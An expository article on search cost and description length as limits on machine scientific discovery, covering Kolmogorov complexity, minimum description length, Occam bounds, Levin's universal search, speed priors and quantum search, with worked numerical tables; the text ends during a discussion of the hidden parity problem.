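# Search cost and description length as limits on scientific discovery by machines

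## Writing a law down, confirming it and finding it are three different costs

Automated scientific discovery is the use of computers to find laws that account for observations. A law may be a formula, such as the one relating the length of a planet's year to its distance from the sun, or a program that reproduces a series of measurements. Computer scientists who study the limits of this work treat a law as a string of symbols in some language. They can then ask what it takes to write the string down, to confirm it against its rivals, and to find it.

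The effort needed to write down, confirm and find the same law can differ by dozens of orders of magnitude. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two masses as Gm₁m₂/r². With each operator written before the things it acts on, the formula is / × × G m₁ m₂ × r r, which is nine symbols. An alphabet of 32 symbols needs five bits for each, so the formula takes 45 bits, and stating the value of G to a few digits takes another dozen or so. But there are 2^45, or about 35 trillion, strings of the same length, and each further bit doubles the number. A person who has the law can copy it out in seconds, while a machine that has only the alphabet and some data must find it among all those strings. Even 45 bits is an underestimate, because the alphabet already contains mass, distance and multiplication, which somebody had to think of first.

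### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

The description length of a law is the number of bits it takes to write the law down in a fixed language. *Understanding Machine Learning*, a standard textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), allows almost any language, including English, a programming language or a set of mathematical formulas, so long as each candidate law gets its own string of zeros and ones.

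The choice of language does affect a formula's length, however. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, assigns a length of k log n to a formula with k symbols, n of them distinct. If the language has a symbol for the tangent, tan(x) has two symbols, both distinct, and a length of 2 bits. If it has only sine, cosine and division, the same function is written sin(x)/cos(x), which has five symbols, four of them distinct, and a length of 10 bits.

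One way to escape such accidents of notation is to let the language be that of a general-purpose computer. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

U is a universal machine (a computer that can run any program), p is a program, and |p| is its length in bits. The first million digits of π have low complexity because a short program can print them. For a record of a million coin tosses, the shortest such program is almost certainly about as long as the record itself, so the complexity is close to a million bits.

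The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published the definition in 1965. In the English translation, *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1968), he begins with an older and simpler measure, in which a choice among N possibilities carries log₂ N bits of information. Ray Solomonoff, an American who worked on machine induction, had come to much the same idea in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964). He wanted to know how probable a sequence is before any evidence comes in, and based the answer on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine produce it. Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, describes complexity as a by-product of that theory.

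The argument below relies on a few facts about K(x), which Fortnow lists in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Computational Complexity*. K(x) is never much greater than the length of x, because a program can contain x in full and print it. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of n bits have a program more than ten bits shorter than themselves, because there are too few programs that short. A long record of data that follows from a short law is therefore rare and unlikely to be an accident.

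Fortnow's list also includes the invariance theorem: changing the universal machine alters K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x. This is because a program for one machine will run on another if a translator goes in front of it, and the translator has a fixed length. The choice of language therefore matters little for very long strings, but it can matter a lot for a law of 100 bits, because a translator can easily be longer than the law. Solomonoff was already asking in 1964 how far the results depended on the machine. Another drawback is that no program can compute K(x) for every x. In practice, people who measure the length of a law therefore pick a concrete language and stay with it.

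### Code lengths are probabilities in another form

Description lengths can be converted into probabilities if the language is prefix-free, meaning that no complete description is the beginning of a longer one. A machine that reads such a description bit by bit can detect where it ends. The operator-first notation for Newton's formula is prefix-free because after / × × G m₁ m₂ × r r every operator has its two arguments, and nothing more can follow.

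Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, writing down 0 or 1 each time, and stops when the bits form a complete description. A particular description of length L comes up with probability 2^(−L). In a prefix-free language, no description is the beginning of another, so these are separate outcomes and their probabilities add up to at most 1. This is Kraft's inequality, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove it with this coin-toss argument. It lets any prefix-free language serve as a prior, which assigns a probability to each candidate before testing. Each extra bit of length halves that probability.

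Probabilities can also be converted into description lengths, by building a code that describes a candidate of probability P in about −log₂ P bits. A probability of one in eight gives 3 bits, and one in a million gives about 20. In its modern form, Solomonoff's idea is to use the prior 2^(−K(x)), with K counted over prefix-free programs. Leonid Levin later proved that this prior is universal, meaning that any other prior from a very wide class, which includes all the computable ones, exceeds it by at most a constant factor. The universal prior is itself incomputable, because K is incomputable.

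A prior also limits how many tests a search needs. Suppose a searcher tests candidates one at a time, starting with the most probable. Because the probabilities sum to at most 1, no more than 1/P candidates can have probability P or higher, so the searcher reaches a candidate of probability P within 1/P tests. For a candidate with a description of L bits, that is 2^L tests. Shortening this kind of search requires a prior that gives the right answer a higher probability, and a searcher who doesn't know the answer needs some other reason to have such a prior. Solomonoff treated the merit of a theory separately from the difficulty of finding it. Grace Solomonoff's *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size* describes how he compared theories by Bayes' rule and used a separate quantity, the "conceptual jump size", for the search.

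### The two-part code

Real data rarely follow a short law exactly, so a bare preference for short laws is not enough. The minimum description length principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, puts simplicity and accuracy on one scale. Imagine sending a set of data D to someone else. One can send the data as they stand, or send a hypothesis H and then whatever corrections the receiver needs to rebuild the data from it. The total length is

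L(D) = L(H) + L(D|H)

and the best hypothesis is the one that makes the total smallest. The first term is the description length of the law. The second is the length of the corrections, and under an efficient code it equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the law gives to the data. A law that makes the data probable leaves little to correct.

A longer law can shorten the total description if it makes fewer errors. Suppose the data are 1,000 yes-or-no results with no obvious pattern, which take 1,000 bits to send as they are. A 100-bit law that gets 950 of them right leaves 50 errors, which take about 286 bits to mark, for a total of 386. A 300-bit law that gets every result right brings the total down to 300. A 500-bit law with the same perfect record would be worse than both, as would a table of all 1,000 results, which is no shorter than the data. Desmond's version of the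 table is a polynomial with as many coefficients as there are data points, which passes through every point and usually predicts the next one badly.

For Desmond, this common scale is the main attraction. Programs that search for formulas have usually scored accuracy and complexity separately, which leaves the user with a set of formulas, each the most accurate at its own complexity, and no principled way to choose among them. The two-part code provides one, but only for hypotheses that somebody has already written down. The formula for L(D) has no term for the work of coming up with H.

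### Why confirmation is cheap

The hypothesis space is the set of all candidate laws a search could propose. Learning theorists call this set H. The two-part code uses H for a single hypothesis, but from here on H is the set, and |H| is the number of candidates in it. A verifier is a procedure that checks whether a proposed candidate is right, such as a comparison with data or, in mathematics, a proof checker. Search cost is the total effort, in computing or experiments, that a searcher uses before it finds and recognises the right candidate. Blind search tries candidates in an order that uses no knowledge of the problem.

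The number of observations needed to single out one candidate grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, |H|. If an experimenter can always devise an experiment for which half of the surviving candidates predict one result and half predict the other, each outcome eliminates half of them, as in the game of twenty questions. So twenty experiments are enough for a million candidates, and a hundred are enough for 2^100.

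A related theorem in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's book covers a learner who cannot choose the experiments. The learner keeps a list of the candidates that agree with the results so far and predicts each new result by majority vote among them. Whenever the prediction is wrong, at least half of the candidates were wrong, and the learner removes them. As long as the true law is on the list, the learner therefore makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, even if an opponent picks the cases. A learner who instead follows any one surviving candidate may make as many as |H| − 1 mistakes.

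The learner has to consult every surviving candidate to take the vote, which at the start means all of them. The logarithm limits only the number of mistakes, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David say that they ignore computation at this point in the book. The number of experiments needed can also far exceed the logarithm, because some hypothesis spaces do not split in half. Suppose there are a million candidates, and candidate number j predicts "yes" in case j and "no" in every other case. A learner who always says "no" errs only once. But someone who wants to know which candidate is true, and can test only one case at a time, rules out a single candidate with each "no" and may need 999,999 trials.

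For observations that simply arrive, and that nobody designs, the standard result is the Occam bound. If

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that agrees with all m observations is wrong on at most a fraction ε of future cases. Here m is the number of observations, ln is the natural logarithm, ε is the error rate that the scientist is willing to tolerate, and δ is the risk of having drawn a misleading sample. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, prove it in a few lines:

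- Take one bad candidate, with an error rate above ε. It passes a single random test with probability below 1 − ε.
- It passes m independent tests with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
- There are at most |H| bad candidates, so the chance that any of them passes all the tests is at most |H|e^(−εm).
- Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

The number of candidates only multiplies an exponential that shrinks with every observation, so a modest amount of data can rule out an enormous number of rivals.

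The proof rests on assumptions that laboratory science often breaks. The true law must be in H. The observations must be free of noise, since one bad reading would eliminate the true law. They must also be independent draws from a single source, and future cases must come from that source too. The first two assumptions can be relaxed. When there is noise, or when no candidate in H is exactly right, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a bound with ε² in place of ε, but it guarantees only that the learner does nearly as well as the best candidate in H.

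Even under ideal conditions, the bound guarantees only that a law is approximately right on cases like those already seen. The true law is identifiable if the available data are enough to distinguish it from its rivals, given unlimited computing. Two formulas for the stretch of a spring, for example, may agree for every weight in the laboratory but differ for heavier ones. Neither more measurements with the same weights nor a faster computer will show which formula is correct.

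### What the bound has to do with Occam's razor

The bound owes its name to Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simpler of two explanations, and the link runs through description length. A short law belongs to a small set, because there are only 2^L strings of L bits, and it takes fewer observations to clear a small set of impostors. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a version that covers laws of every length at once and tolerates noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of any law h on new cases is at most its error on the m observations plus

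√( (|h| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m )

where |h| is the length of h in bits. Put 7,400 observations and δ = 0.01 into this formula. A 100-bit law that fits them all then has a guaranteed error rate of at most about 8 per cent, while for a 1,000-bit law with the same perfect fit the guarantee is only 26 per cent.

Philosophers disagree about whether such results justify Occam's razor. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) describes how authors have cited them in its support, and *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* stresses how narrow their setting is, with noiseless, independent samples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David raise the most serious difficulty. One can always invent a language that describes a favoured law in 3 bits and its rival in 100,000, and the theorem holds for that language too. The guarantee depends on the scientist fixing the language before seeing the data,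 and so dividing a limited amount of trust among the candidates in advance. The theorem gives no reason to think that laws that are short in our notation are more likely to be true. Any prediction of how hard a discovery will be that uses description length therefore depends on the language chosen.

### A law of 100 bits

Suppose the true law is 100 bits long and a scientist wants an error rate of at most 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, so that ε = δ = 0.01. The natural logarithm of 2^100 is 69.3 and that of 100 is 4.6, and dividing their sum by 0.01 gives about 7,400 observations. A graduate student with a decent instrument could collect that many. Even with noise, the weaker bound requires only about 1.5 million observations.

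There are about 1.3 × 10^30 candidates of that length. A machine that tests 10^18 candidates a second, roughly the rate at which the first exascale supercomputers perform arithmetic operations, would need about 40,000 years to test them all and, on average, half that to find the right one. The same calculation for other lengths shows how quickly the gap between the two requirements grows.

| Length of the law | Observations that suffice (ε = δ = 0.01) | Candidates of that length | Time to test them all at 10^18 a second |
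|---|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | 3,900 | 1.1 × 10^15 | about a thousandth of a second |
| 75 bits | 5,700 | 3.8 × 10^22 | about 10 hours |
| 100 bits | 7,400 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40,000 years |
| 150 bits | 10,900 | 1.4 × 10^45 | 4.5 × 10^19 years |

Each extra bit requires about 69 more observations and doubles the search, so a computer a thousand times faster extends the reach of blind search by 10 bits, and one a million times faster by 20. By this arithmetic, brute force works without any insight up to a fairly sharp limit, somewhere between 75 and 100 bits, and is infeasible beyond it.

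The figure of 40,000 years is an underestimate, because it counts examining a candidate as one operation. If the machine compared every candidate with all 7,400 observations, the search would take about 300 million years. It can avoid this because most wrong candidates fail early. A candidate that is wrong half the time is rejected after two observations on average. Rejecting candidates early makes the search thousands of times faster, but the search time still grows exponentially with description length. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David make the same comparison for computer programs of up to 1,000 bits. The amount of data needed is proportional to 1,000, while an exhaustive search has to go through at least 2^1000 programs, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe.

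A large hypothesis space makes blind search slow, but some problems can be solved much faster by other methods. Blumer and colleagues discuss a learner who has to work out what people mean by a man of "medium build", assuming they mean a range of weights and a range of heights. The hypothesis is then a rectangle defined by four numbers. If the computer stores each number in 64 bits, the hypothesis has 256 bits, and blind search would face about 10^77 candidates. The learner can instead find the lightest, heaviest, shortest and tallest men whom people have called medium, and draw the rectangle around them. This takes one pass through the data, and Blumer and colleagues calculate that about 2,400 examples give 1 per cent error with 99 per cent confidence.

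The rectangle is easy because each of its sides shows up separately in the data, so the learner can settle the four numbers one by one. Few problems have this property. Blumer and colleagues add that finding the simplest explanation of a sample is in general NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Their earlier theorem, in *Occam's razor* (1987), has the same limitation. It shows that any fast method for producing a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with the data can be turned into a fast method of learning, but it doesn't provide a fast method for producing that hypothesis.

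### A short law may be slow to run

Each test so far has been quick, but a verifier must work out what a law predicts before comparing it with data, and even a short law can take a long time to compute. Fortnow remarks that the plain definition of Kolmogorov complexity would make a complexity theorist cringe, since a small program is of little use if it needs the lifetime of the universe to produce its output. If a law is a simulation that takes an hour to produce one prediction, a single computer needs about ten months to check it against 7,400 observations, even if the correct law is the only candidate tested.

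The lecture notes *Lecture 9. Resource bounded KC* illustrate the gap between length and running time with a book on number theory. A short program can derive every theorem in the book by listing all possible proofs, so the book's complexity is tiny, but the program would take an immense time to finish. The computer scientist Charles Bennett developed this idea into a measure he named logical depth. Roughly, an object is deep if every program close to the shortest one takes a long time to produce it. The definition includes programs slightly longer than the shortest because a few extra bits may make a program vastly faster.

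Because of this gap, a learning algorithm can appear efficient without finding a law. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe one that stores its data and outputs the instruction "search for the best law and apply it" as its hypothesis. Learning then takes no time, but the whole search has to be run for every prediction. To rule this out, they require that applying a hypothesis take no longer than producing it did.

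If the candidates can be any program, some will never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell in advance which ones. A searcher who runs each program to the end before starting the next will eventually get stuck on a wrong one that never stops. A workable search therefore has to decide how much time to give each program as well as what order to try them in. The best-known method is Levin's universal search, which runs all programs side by side and gives shorter ones more time.

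## Levin's universal search and its time bound

Suppose two algorithms might solve a problem and nobody knows which is faster. A computer can run both at half speed and stop as soon as one produces an answer that passes a check. At worst, this takes twice as long as running the faster algorithm alone. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, introduces universal search with this example because Levin's method does the same with all possible programs. There are infinitely many programs, so they cannot have equal shares of the time, and a program of length l gets a fraction 2^(−l) of it.

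Levin introduced universal search in his 1973 paper *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, which studies tasks of finding, for a given string x, a string y such that x and y together pass a fast test. Examples include finding a short proof of a statement and, if a law can be compared with data quickly, finding a law y that accounts for data x. Most of the two-page paper concerns six tasks that are as hard as any other of this kind, and this result made it one of the founding texts of the theory of NP-completeness. Universal search appears only near the end, as a one-sentence theorem without a proof. According to the theorem, every such task has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor, plus an amount that grows no faster than some power of the length of x.

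### How the search runs

Universal search needs a verifier and a prefix-free programming language. It works in phases, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Phase i has four steps:

1. Take every program p whose length |p| is at most i bits.
2. Give the program the problem, for example a table of data, and run it for 2^(i − |p|) steps. The steps that the verifier needs to check the output count towards this limit.
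3. If the verifier accepts an output, stop and return it.
4. If no program succeeds, start again from the beginning in phase i + 1.

Each new phase doubles the time for every program and adds programs one bit longer. Programs that never stop cannot stall the search, because each runs for only a limited time in any phase.

A toy language with just four programs, 0, 10, 110 and 111, shows how the steps add up.

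| Phase | Steps for 0 | Steps for 10 | Steps for 110 | Steps for 111 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | – | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 32 |

If 110 is the only program that solves the problem and it needs three steps, it succeeds in phase 5. By then the search has used at most 60 steps.

### The proof of the bound

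The number of steps in phase i is the sum of 2^(i − |p|) over all the programs p in it, which is 2^i times the sum of 2^(−|p|). By Kraft's inequality, the second sum is at most 1, so the phase takes at most 2^i steps.

Now take any program of length l that produces an acceptable answer in t steps, checking included. It succeeds in the first phase that allows it t steps, which is the first whole number i with

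i ≥ l + log₂ t

This i is less than l + log₂ t + 1. All the phases up to and including it cost at most 2 + 4 + … + 2^i steps, which is less than 2^(i+1). Therefore

search time < 4 · 2^l · t

The factor 2^l comes from sharing the computer among all programs. In the remaining factor of 4, one 2 accounts for the earlier phases and the other for rounding i up to a whole number. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives a version of the proof that goes back to Solomonoff. It has 2 in place of 4 because it assumes that the last time limit is exactly t. Neither version includes the overhead of switching between programs.

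The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, so the search takes no longer than the smallest value of 4 · 2^l · t among those programs, even if nobody knows in advance which program has that value.

Allocating time by program length can greatly reduce the slowdown. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a cruder scheme that numbers the programs. Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every second step of those left over, and so on, which gives the order 1213121412131215. Program number k then runs at a fraction 2^(−k) of full speed. A 20-bit program can be about the millionth on the list, so its slowdown can be about 2^1,000,000, compared with 2^20 under universal search. Yet Hutter points out that this scheme is slower than universal search only by a constant factor. Universal search is itself a program with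 a fixed number on the list, so the crude scheme runs it too.

### Kt complexity

The bound combines length and time in a single quantity. The Kt complexity of a string x is

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ t : p outputs x within t steps }

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) note in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* that a program delivers its output in phase i exactly when its length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most i. Universal search therefore produces x in fewer than 4 · 2^Kt(x) steps, or roughly 2^Kt(x). If the programs can read some data D, Kt(x|D) replaces Kt(x), with the same definition except that p receives D as input. Adding the verifier's steps to t accounts for its work.

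In this measure, doubling the running time adds as much as one more bit of length. Suppose a 30-bit program produces a string in 2^40 steps, about a trillion, and a 50-bit program produces the same string in 2^10 steps. Their totals are 70 and 60, so universal search gets the string from the longer program about a thousand times sooner. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it counts only the shorter program's 30 bits.

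Unlike K, Kt is computable. A program that contains and prints x gives an upper limit on Kt(x), so only programs with a smaller total need to be tried, each for a limited time. The calculation may still be very slow. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, explain that exponential time is enough to decide whether Kt(x) is below a given number. Nobody has proved that polynomial time is not enough, and the question has long been open.

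### Some numbers

Suppose the successful program needs a million steps, including the check. The search then takes at most about 4 × 10^12 steps if the program is 20 bits long, and at most about 5 × 10^24 if it is 60 bits long. The last column of the table is for a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second.

| Length of the program | Steps (t = 10^6) | Time at 10^18 steps a second |
|---|---|---|
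| 20 bits | 4.2 × 10^12 | 4 millionths of a second |
| 40 bits | 4.4 × 10^18 | 4 seconds |
| 60 bits | 4.6 × 10^24 | 53 days |
| 80 bits | 4.8 × 10^30 | 150,000 years |
| 100 bits | 5.1 × 10^36 | 160 billion years |

An ordinary computer running a billion steps a second would finish the 20-bit search in a little over an hour and the 60-bit search in about 150 million years.

### The exponent is the length of the method

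The l in the bound is the length of the program that finds the answer, which can differ greatly from the length of the answer.

The rectangle for men of "medium build" had 256 bits, but the program that finds it doesn't contain the rectangle's four numbers, because the program reads them from the data. In a language with commands for "smallest" and "largest", this program might be 40 bits long and take 10,000 steps. Universal search would then find the rectangle within about 4 × 10^16 steps, which the fast machine in the table performs in less than a tenth of a second.

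A method for finding a law can also be much longer than the law. Curve-fitting programs often run to many thousands of bits, while the law they return may be only 45 bits long. Universal search can find a single short law without such a program, because another program contains the law and prints it. This program is longer than the law only by a print instruction and, where necessary, a translator from the law's notation into the machine's language. Its length helps set an upper limit on the search time. As with the invariance theorem, though, the translator may be longer than the law.

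The factor 2^l also stays the same from one instance of a problem to the next. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, write the bound as

T_U(x) ≤ 2^ℓ(A) · T_A(x)

where A is any program that solves the task, ℓ(A) is its length, T_A(x) is the time it takes on instance x, and T_U(x) is the time universal search takes. Consider the task of splitting a whole number into its prime factors. The same program works for a number of 10 digits and for one of 1,000, so ℓ(A) does not change. As the numbers grow, universal search slows down at the same rate as the best factoring program, including one that nobody has discovered yet. In this sense it is already an optimal algorithm for factoring.

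The constant can be so large that this optimality has no practical value; for a 1,000-bit program it is about 10^301. Hutter (2002) warns that the usual notation for running times can be severely misleading because it drops constant factors, even one as large as 10^42. Dropping the constant makes sense when solving ever larger instances of one problem, but a physicist looking for the law of gravitation has only one instance, so the constant accounts for nearly all of the running time.

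The searcher can divide its time according to any prior P over programs, not just one based on length. If program p gets a fraction P(p) of the time, the slowdown is 1/P(p), and 2^l is the special case P(p) = 2^(−l). Achille and Soatto build on Solomonoff's idea that experience with earlier problems can improve the prior and so reduce the slowdown. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* mentions practical relatives of universal search that give up universality to search a limited set of programs with only a small slowdown.

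### Hutter's algorithm

In the 2002 paper, Hutter removes the factor 2^l from the running time, in exchange for a very large added term. The algorithm applies to problems with a formal specification, such as multiplying two matrices. It needs no separate verifier, because it relies only on programs with a proof of correctness. Three processes share the computer:

- A search through all proofs gets 10 per cent of the time. It looks for proofs that some program p meets the specification and never takes longer than a time bound t_p, and adds each such pair to a list.
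- A comparison of time bounds gets another 10 per cent. It calculates t_p(x) for the pairs on the list, giving shorter pairs more time as universal search does, and records the program with the lowest bound for the problem x.
- The remaining 80 per cent goes to running the program that currently has the lowest bound, for 1 step, then 2, then 4, and so on. Whenever a program with a lower bound turns up, the next run uses that one.

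For every program p that has such a proof, the total time is at most

5 · t_p(x) + d_p · (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p

Hutter illustrates this with matrix multiplication. The school method for two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ steps, and a faster method takes a number of steps proportional to n^2.81. When Hutter wrote, nobody knew whether a program with a running time proportional to n² log n existed. If one exists and has a suitable proof, Hutter's algorithm is at most about five times slower than that program on large enough matrices, even though nobody has found it.

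The exponential growth is now in the other two terms. The factor d_p is 40 times 2 to the power of the combined length of the program and its time bound, and c_p grows roughly as 2 to the power of the length of the proof. A proof of 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, already makes c_p larger than 10^300 steps. If the algorithm keeps its place in the list of proofs, it has to take these steps only once, so in principle they could be spread over many instances, but again this does not help someone with a single law to find.

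Chedid proposes a simpler search through proofs and derives a running time proportional to t_p(x) times the square of the proof's length, with no exponential term. But the derivation assumes that the search ends within t_p(x) steps. Chedid's procedure does not finish writing out a proof of length l until its time limit reaches about l · 2^l, so the assumption fails unless the program itself runs for that long. The running time therefore still has an exponential term for any problem of ordinary size.

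Both algorithms also need a precisely specified problem. Hutter concedes that the theorem does not help with poorly specified ones. "Find the law behind these measurements" is poorly specified until somebody states exactly what counts as a law, for instance the formula with the lowest total description length.

### The speed prior

Solomonoff's prior gives a program of length |p| the weight 2^(−|p|), however slow it is. In 2002 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior, which also penalises running time. Filan and colleagues study it together with a variant of their own that follows Kt directly:

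S(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x)

The sum covers all programs p whose output begins with x, and t(p, x) is the time p takes to print x. A program's weight halves with each extra bit and with each doubling of its running time. Schmidhuber's original is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to using 2^(−2|p|) in the numerator, so it penalises length more heavily. Under the variant, the strings that no program can print within t steps have a combined probability of at most 1/t.

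Filan and colleagues prove that if some program can compute a deterministic sequence in polynomial time, a predictor based on the variant makes a number of errors that grows only logarithmically with the number of predictions. Both speed priors are computable, unlike Solomonoff's, but neither is computable in polynomial time. Filan and colleagues give general methods for computing them, which take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for the variant.

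Searchers have a practical reason to try fast laws first, because slow ones take longer to test. But these theorems do not show whether the laws of nature tend to be quick to compute.

### What blind search can reach

Universal search uses no knowledge of the problem. If each test reveals only whether a candidate is right, no other blind search is faster, because each failure rules out only one candidate. For N = 2^n candidates and one right answer, Zalka (2008), in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*, gives the average number of tests on an ordinary computer as N/2.

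Many searches also receive a score, such as the number of terms of a sequence that a candidate program reproduces. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, proves that a score doesn't always help. Suppose the score changes only when κ parts of a program change together, each part has d possible settings, and only one combination is an improvement. The worst case then takes on the order of (d − 1)^κ tests. A candidate that changes fewer than κ parts has the same score as the starting program, so the searcher learns nothing from it.

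In one of Silva's examples, a program contains a hidden binary number of k digits, and every wrong guess scores zero. A search that uses only the scores needs about 2^(k−1) tests on average, or about 6 × 10^17 for 60 digits. Yet anyone who looks at the first term of the output can work out the number with a few arithmetic operations per digit.

Silva also shows that, under stricter conditions, the worst case approaches 2^K(s) tests for a target sequence s. The score must show only whether the whole sequence is right, and the target must have a single generating program that takes as many bits to describe as picking one candidate out of the whole search space. This worst case matches Levin's upper bound for the shortest program, apart from that program's running time. Each bit of structural knowledge built into the search then removes at most one bit of searching.

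Silva built a system, OMNIS, to test what such knowledge can do, and ran it on 3,914 sequences of whole numbers and outputs of cellular automata (grids of cells that change by simple rules). OMNIS had ten minutes for each on a single Apple M2 computer. It found programs for 2,383 of them, but many were duplicates, and the successes cover 606 of 2,095 distinct targets. The program for Rule 30, an automaton whose output looks random, is 74.5 bits long. A computer that tested a billion strings a second would need more than 800,000 years to go through the roughly 3 × 10^22 strings of that length.

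OMNIS succeeded because it searches only certain families of programs that Silva chose. Silva also used Rule 30 as an example while developing the system, so a person had done part of the search before the timing began.

Quantum computers can speed up blind search by a limited amount. Lov Grover's algorithm starts with an equal superposition of all N candidates. Each round calls the verifier once and rotates the superposition towards the right candidate by an angle of about 2/√N. After about (π/4)√N rounds, it has rotated about a quarter turn, and measuring it almost certainly gives the right answer. Further rounds rotate it past the right candidate, and the chance of success falls. Zalka proves that no quantum algorithm can do better when the verifier is a black box.

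Grover's algorithm halves the exponent, since √(2^n) is 2^(n/2). *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) gives the example of a 128-bit secret key, which would take roughly 2^64 quantum steps to find instead of 2^128. Doubling the key length restores the original difficulty. Finding a 100-bit law would take about 9 × 10^14 rounds, or 28 years at a million rounds a second. Dividing the candidates among a million ordinary computers makes the search a million times faster, but Zalka shows that using a million quantum computers makes it only a thousand times faster.

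Today's quantum machines are far from making even this gain useful. The course text *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) considers a practical advantage unlikely any time soon because ordinary computers run so much faster. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) reviews several cost estimates and similarly concludes that error correction usually cancels the gain.

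Physics sets a limit on any blind search. In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated how many elementary operations all the matter in the universe can have performed since the Big Bang. Under quantum mechanics, the maximum number of operations a system can perform per second is proportional to its energy. Multiplying this maximum rate for all the matter within the cosmic horizon by the age of the universe gives about 10^120 operations, or nearly 2^400. A computer made of the whole universe therefore could not have tried every string of much more than 400 bits. If each test takes a million steps, the limit for universal search falls to about 377 bits.

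The estimate is accurate only to an order of magnitude, but an error by a factor of a thousand would shift the limit by just 10 bits. Quantum search would raise the limit to roughly 600 bits. This figure combines Zalka's result on parallel machines with a maximum of about 10^60 successive operations, which assumes that no operation takes less than the Planck time, the shortest interval in Lloyd's calculation. For comparison, Lloyd estimated that all the computers built up to about 2001 had performed no more than 2 × 10^31 operations in total, enough to go through the strings of about 104 bits.

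### Where the method breaks

In the bound, t includes the verifier's steps, so a slow check makes the whole search slower. If the check is an hour-long simulation on a computer that performs a billion steps a second, t is at least 3.6 × 10^12, which lengthens the search about as much as adding 42 bits to the program.

A verifier can also be too lenient. If it checks only whether an output reproduces the data, the first program to pass may be one that copies the data from its input. Silva's system accepts a program only if the program is shorter than the data and the system also predicts terms it has not seen. Of the sequences tested, 27 passed only the prediction test and 17 passed only the length test. As a control, Silva shuffled the terms of 201 irregular sequences to destroy their order, and the system accepted none of them.

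No short program will reproduce noisy measurements exactly, so the verifier needs a threshold for acceptable error. The threshold must be strict, because a search through 2^60 programs creates up to 2^60 chances for a wrong program to pass by luck. To keep the expected number of lucky passes below 0.001, the probability that any given wrong program passes must be at most 2^(−70).

The alternative is to search for the lowest total description length, but that search has no natural stopping point. Achille and Soatto describe the same difficulty for any task with a graded score, where the searcher cannot tell when it has reached the maximum or whether searching further would be worth the time. Running time can also vary between runs if the task or the program involves chance, and *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) defines a modified universal search for such cases.

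The method is least suited to problems where each test is a physical experiment. At one experiment a second, 2^60 tests would take about 37 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. A searcher therefore has to reject nearly all the candidates using recorded data or calculation before testing the rest in the laboratory.

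## When a short law is hard to find

Universal search treats a problem as a long list of candidates that includes a right answer. Many problems have more structure, and a method that uses it can skip nearly the whole list. The hidden parity problem, a standard test case in learning theory, shows how much searching such a method can avoid and how easily it can lose that advantage.

An experimenter has a panel of 1,000 switches and a lamp. In each trial, the experimenter sets every switch to 0 or 1 at random and notes whether the lamp comes on. Only five of the switches affect the lamp, which comes on when an odd number of those five are set to 1. Stating the law only requires naming the five switches. There are about 8 × 10^12 ways to choose five switches from 1,000, so the law takes 43 bits to write down, two fewer than Newton's formula.

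A wrong candidate predicts the lamp correctly half the time, so each trial eliminates about half of the wrong candidates. After 53 trials, the chance that any of them survives is less than one in a thousand. A computer testing a billion candidates a second would finish the whole list in a little over two hours.

### Clean data and noisy data

If the lamp is reliable, there is a much faster way. Let s_i be 1 if switch number i affects the lamp and 0 if it doesn't, let x_i be the setting of that switch, and let y be 1 if the lamp is on. Each trial then gives one equation,

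s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀ = y

in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Slightly more than 1,000 trials are normally enough to fix all 1,000 unknowns. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method of adding equations together to get rid of unknowns, solves them in at most about a billion steps, or roughly a second. It takes no longer if more switches affect the lamp. With 500 of them, the law is 995 bits long and has about 3 × 10^299 rivals, and elimination still finds it in a second.

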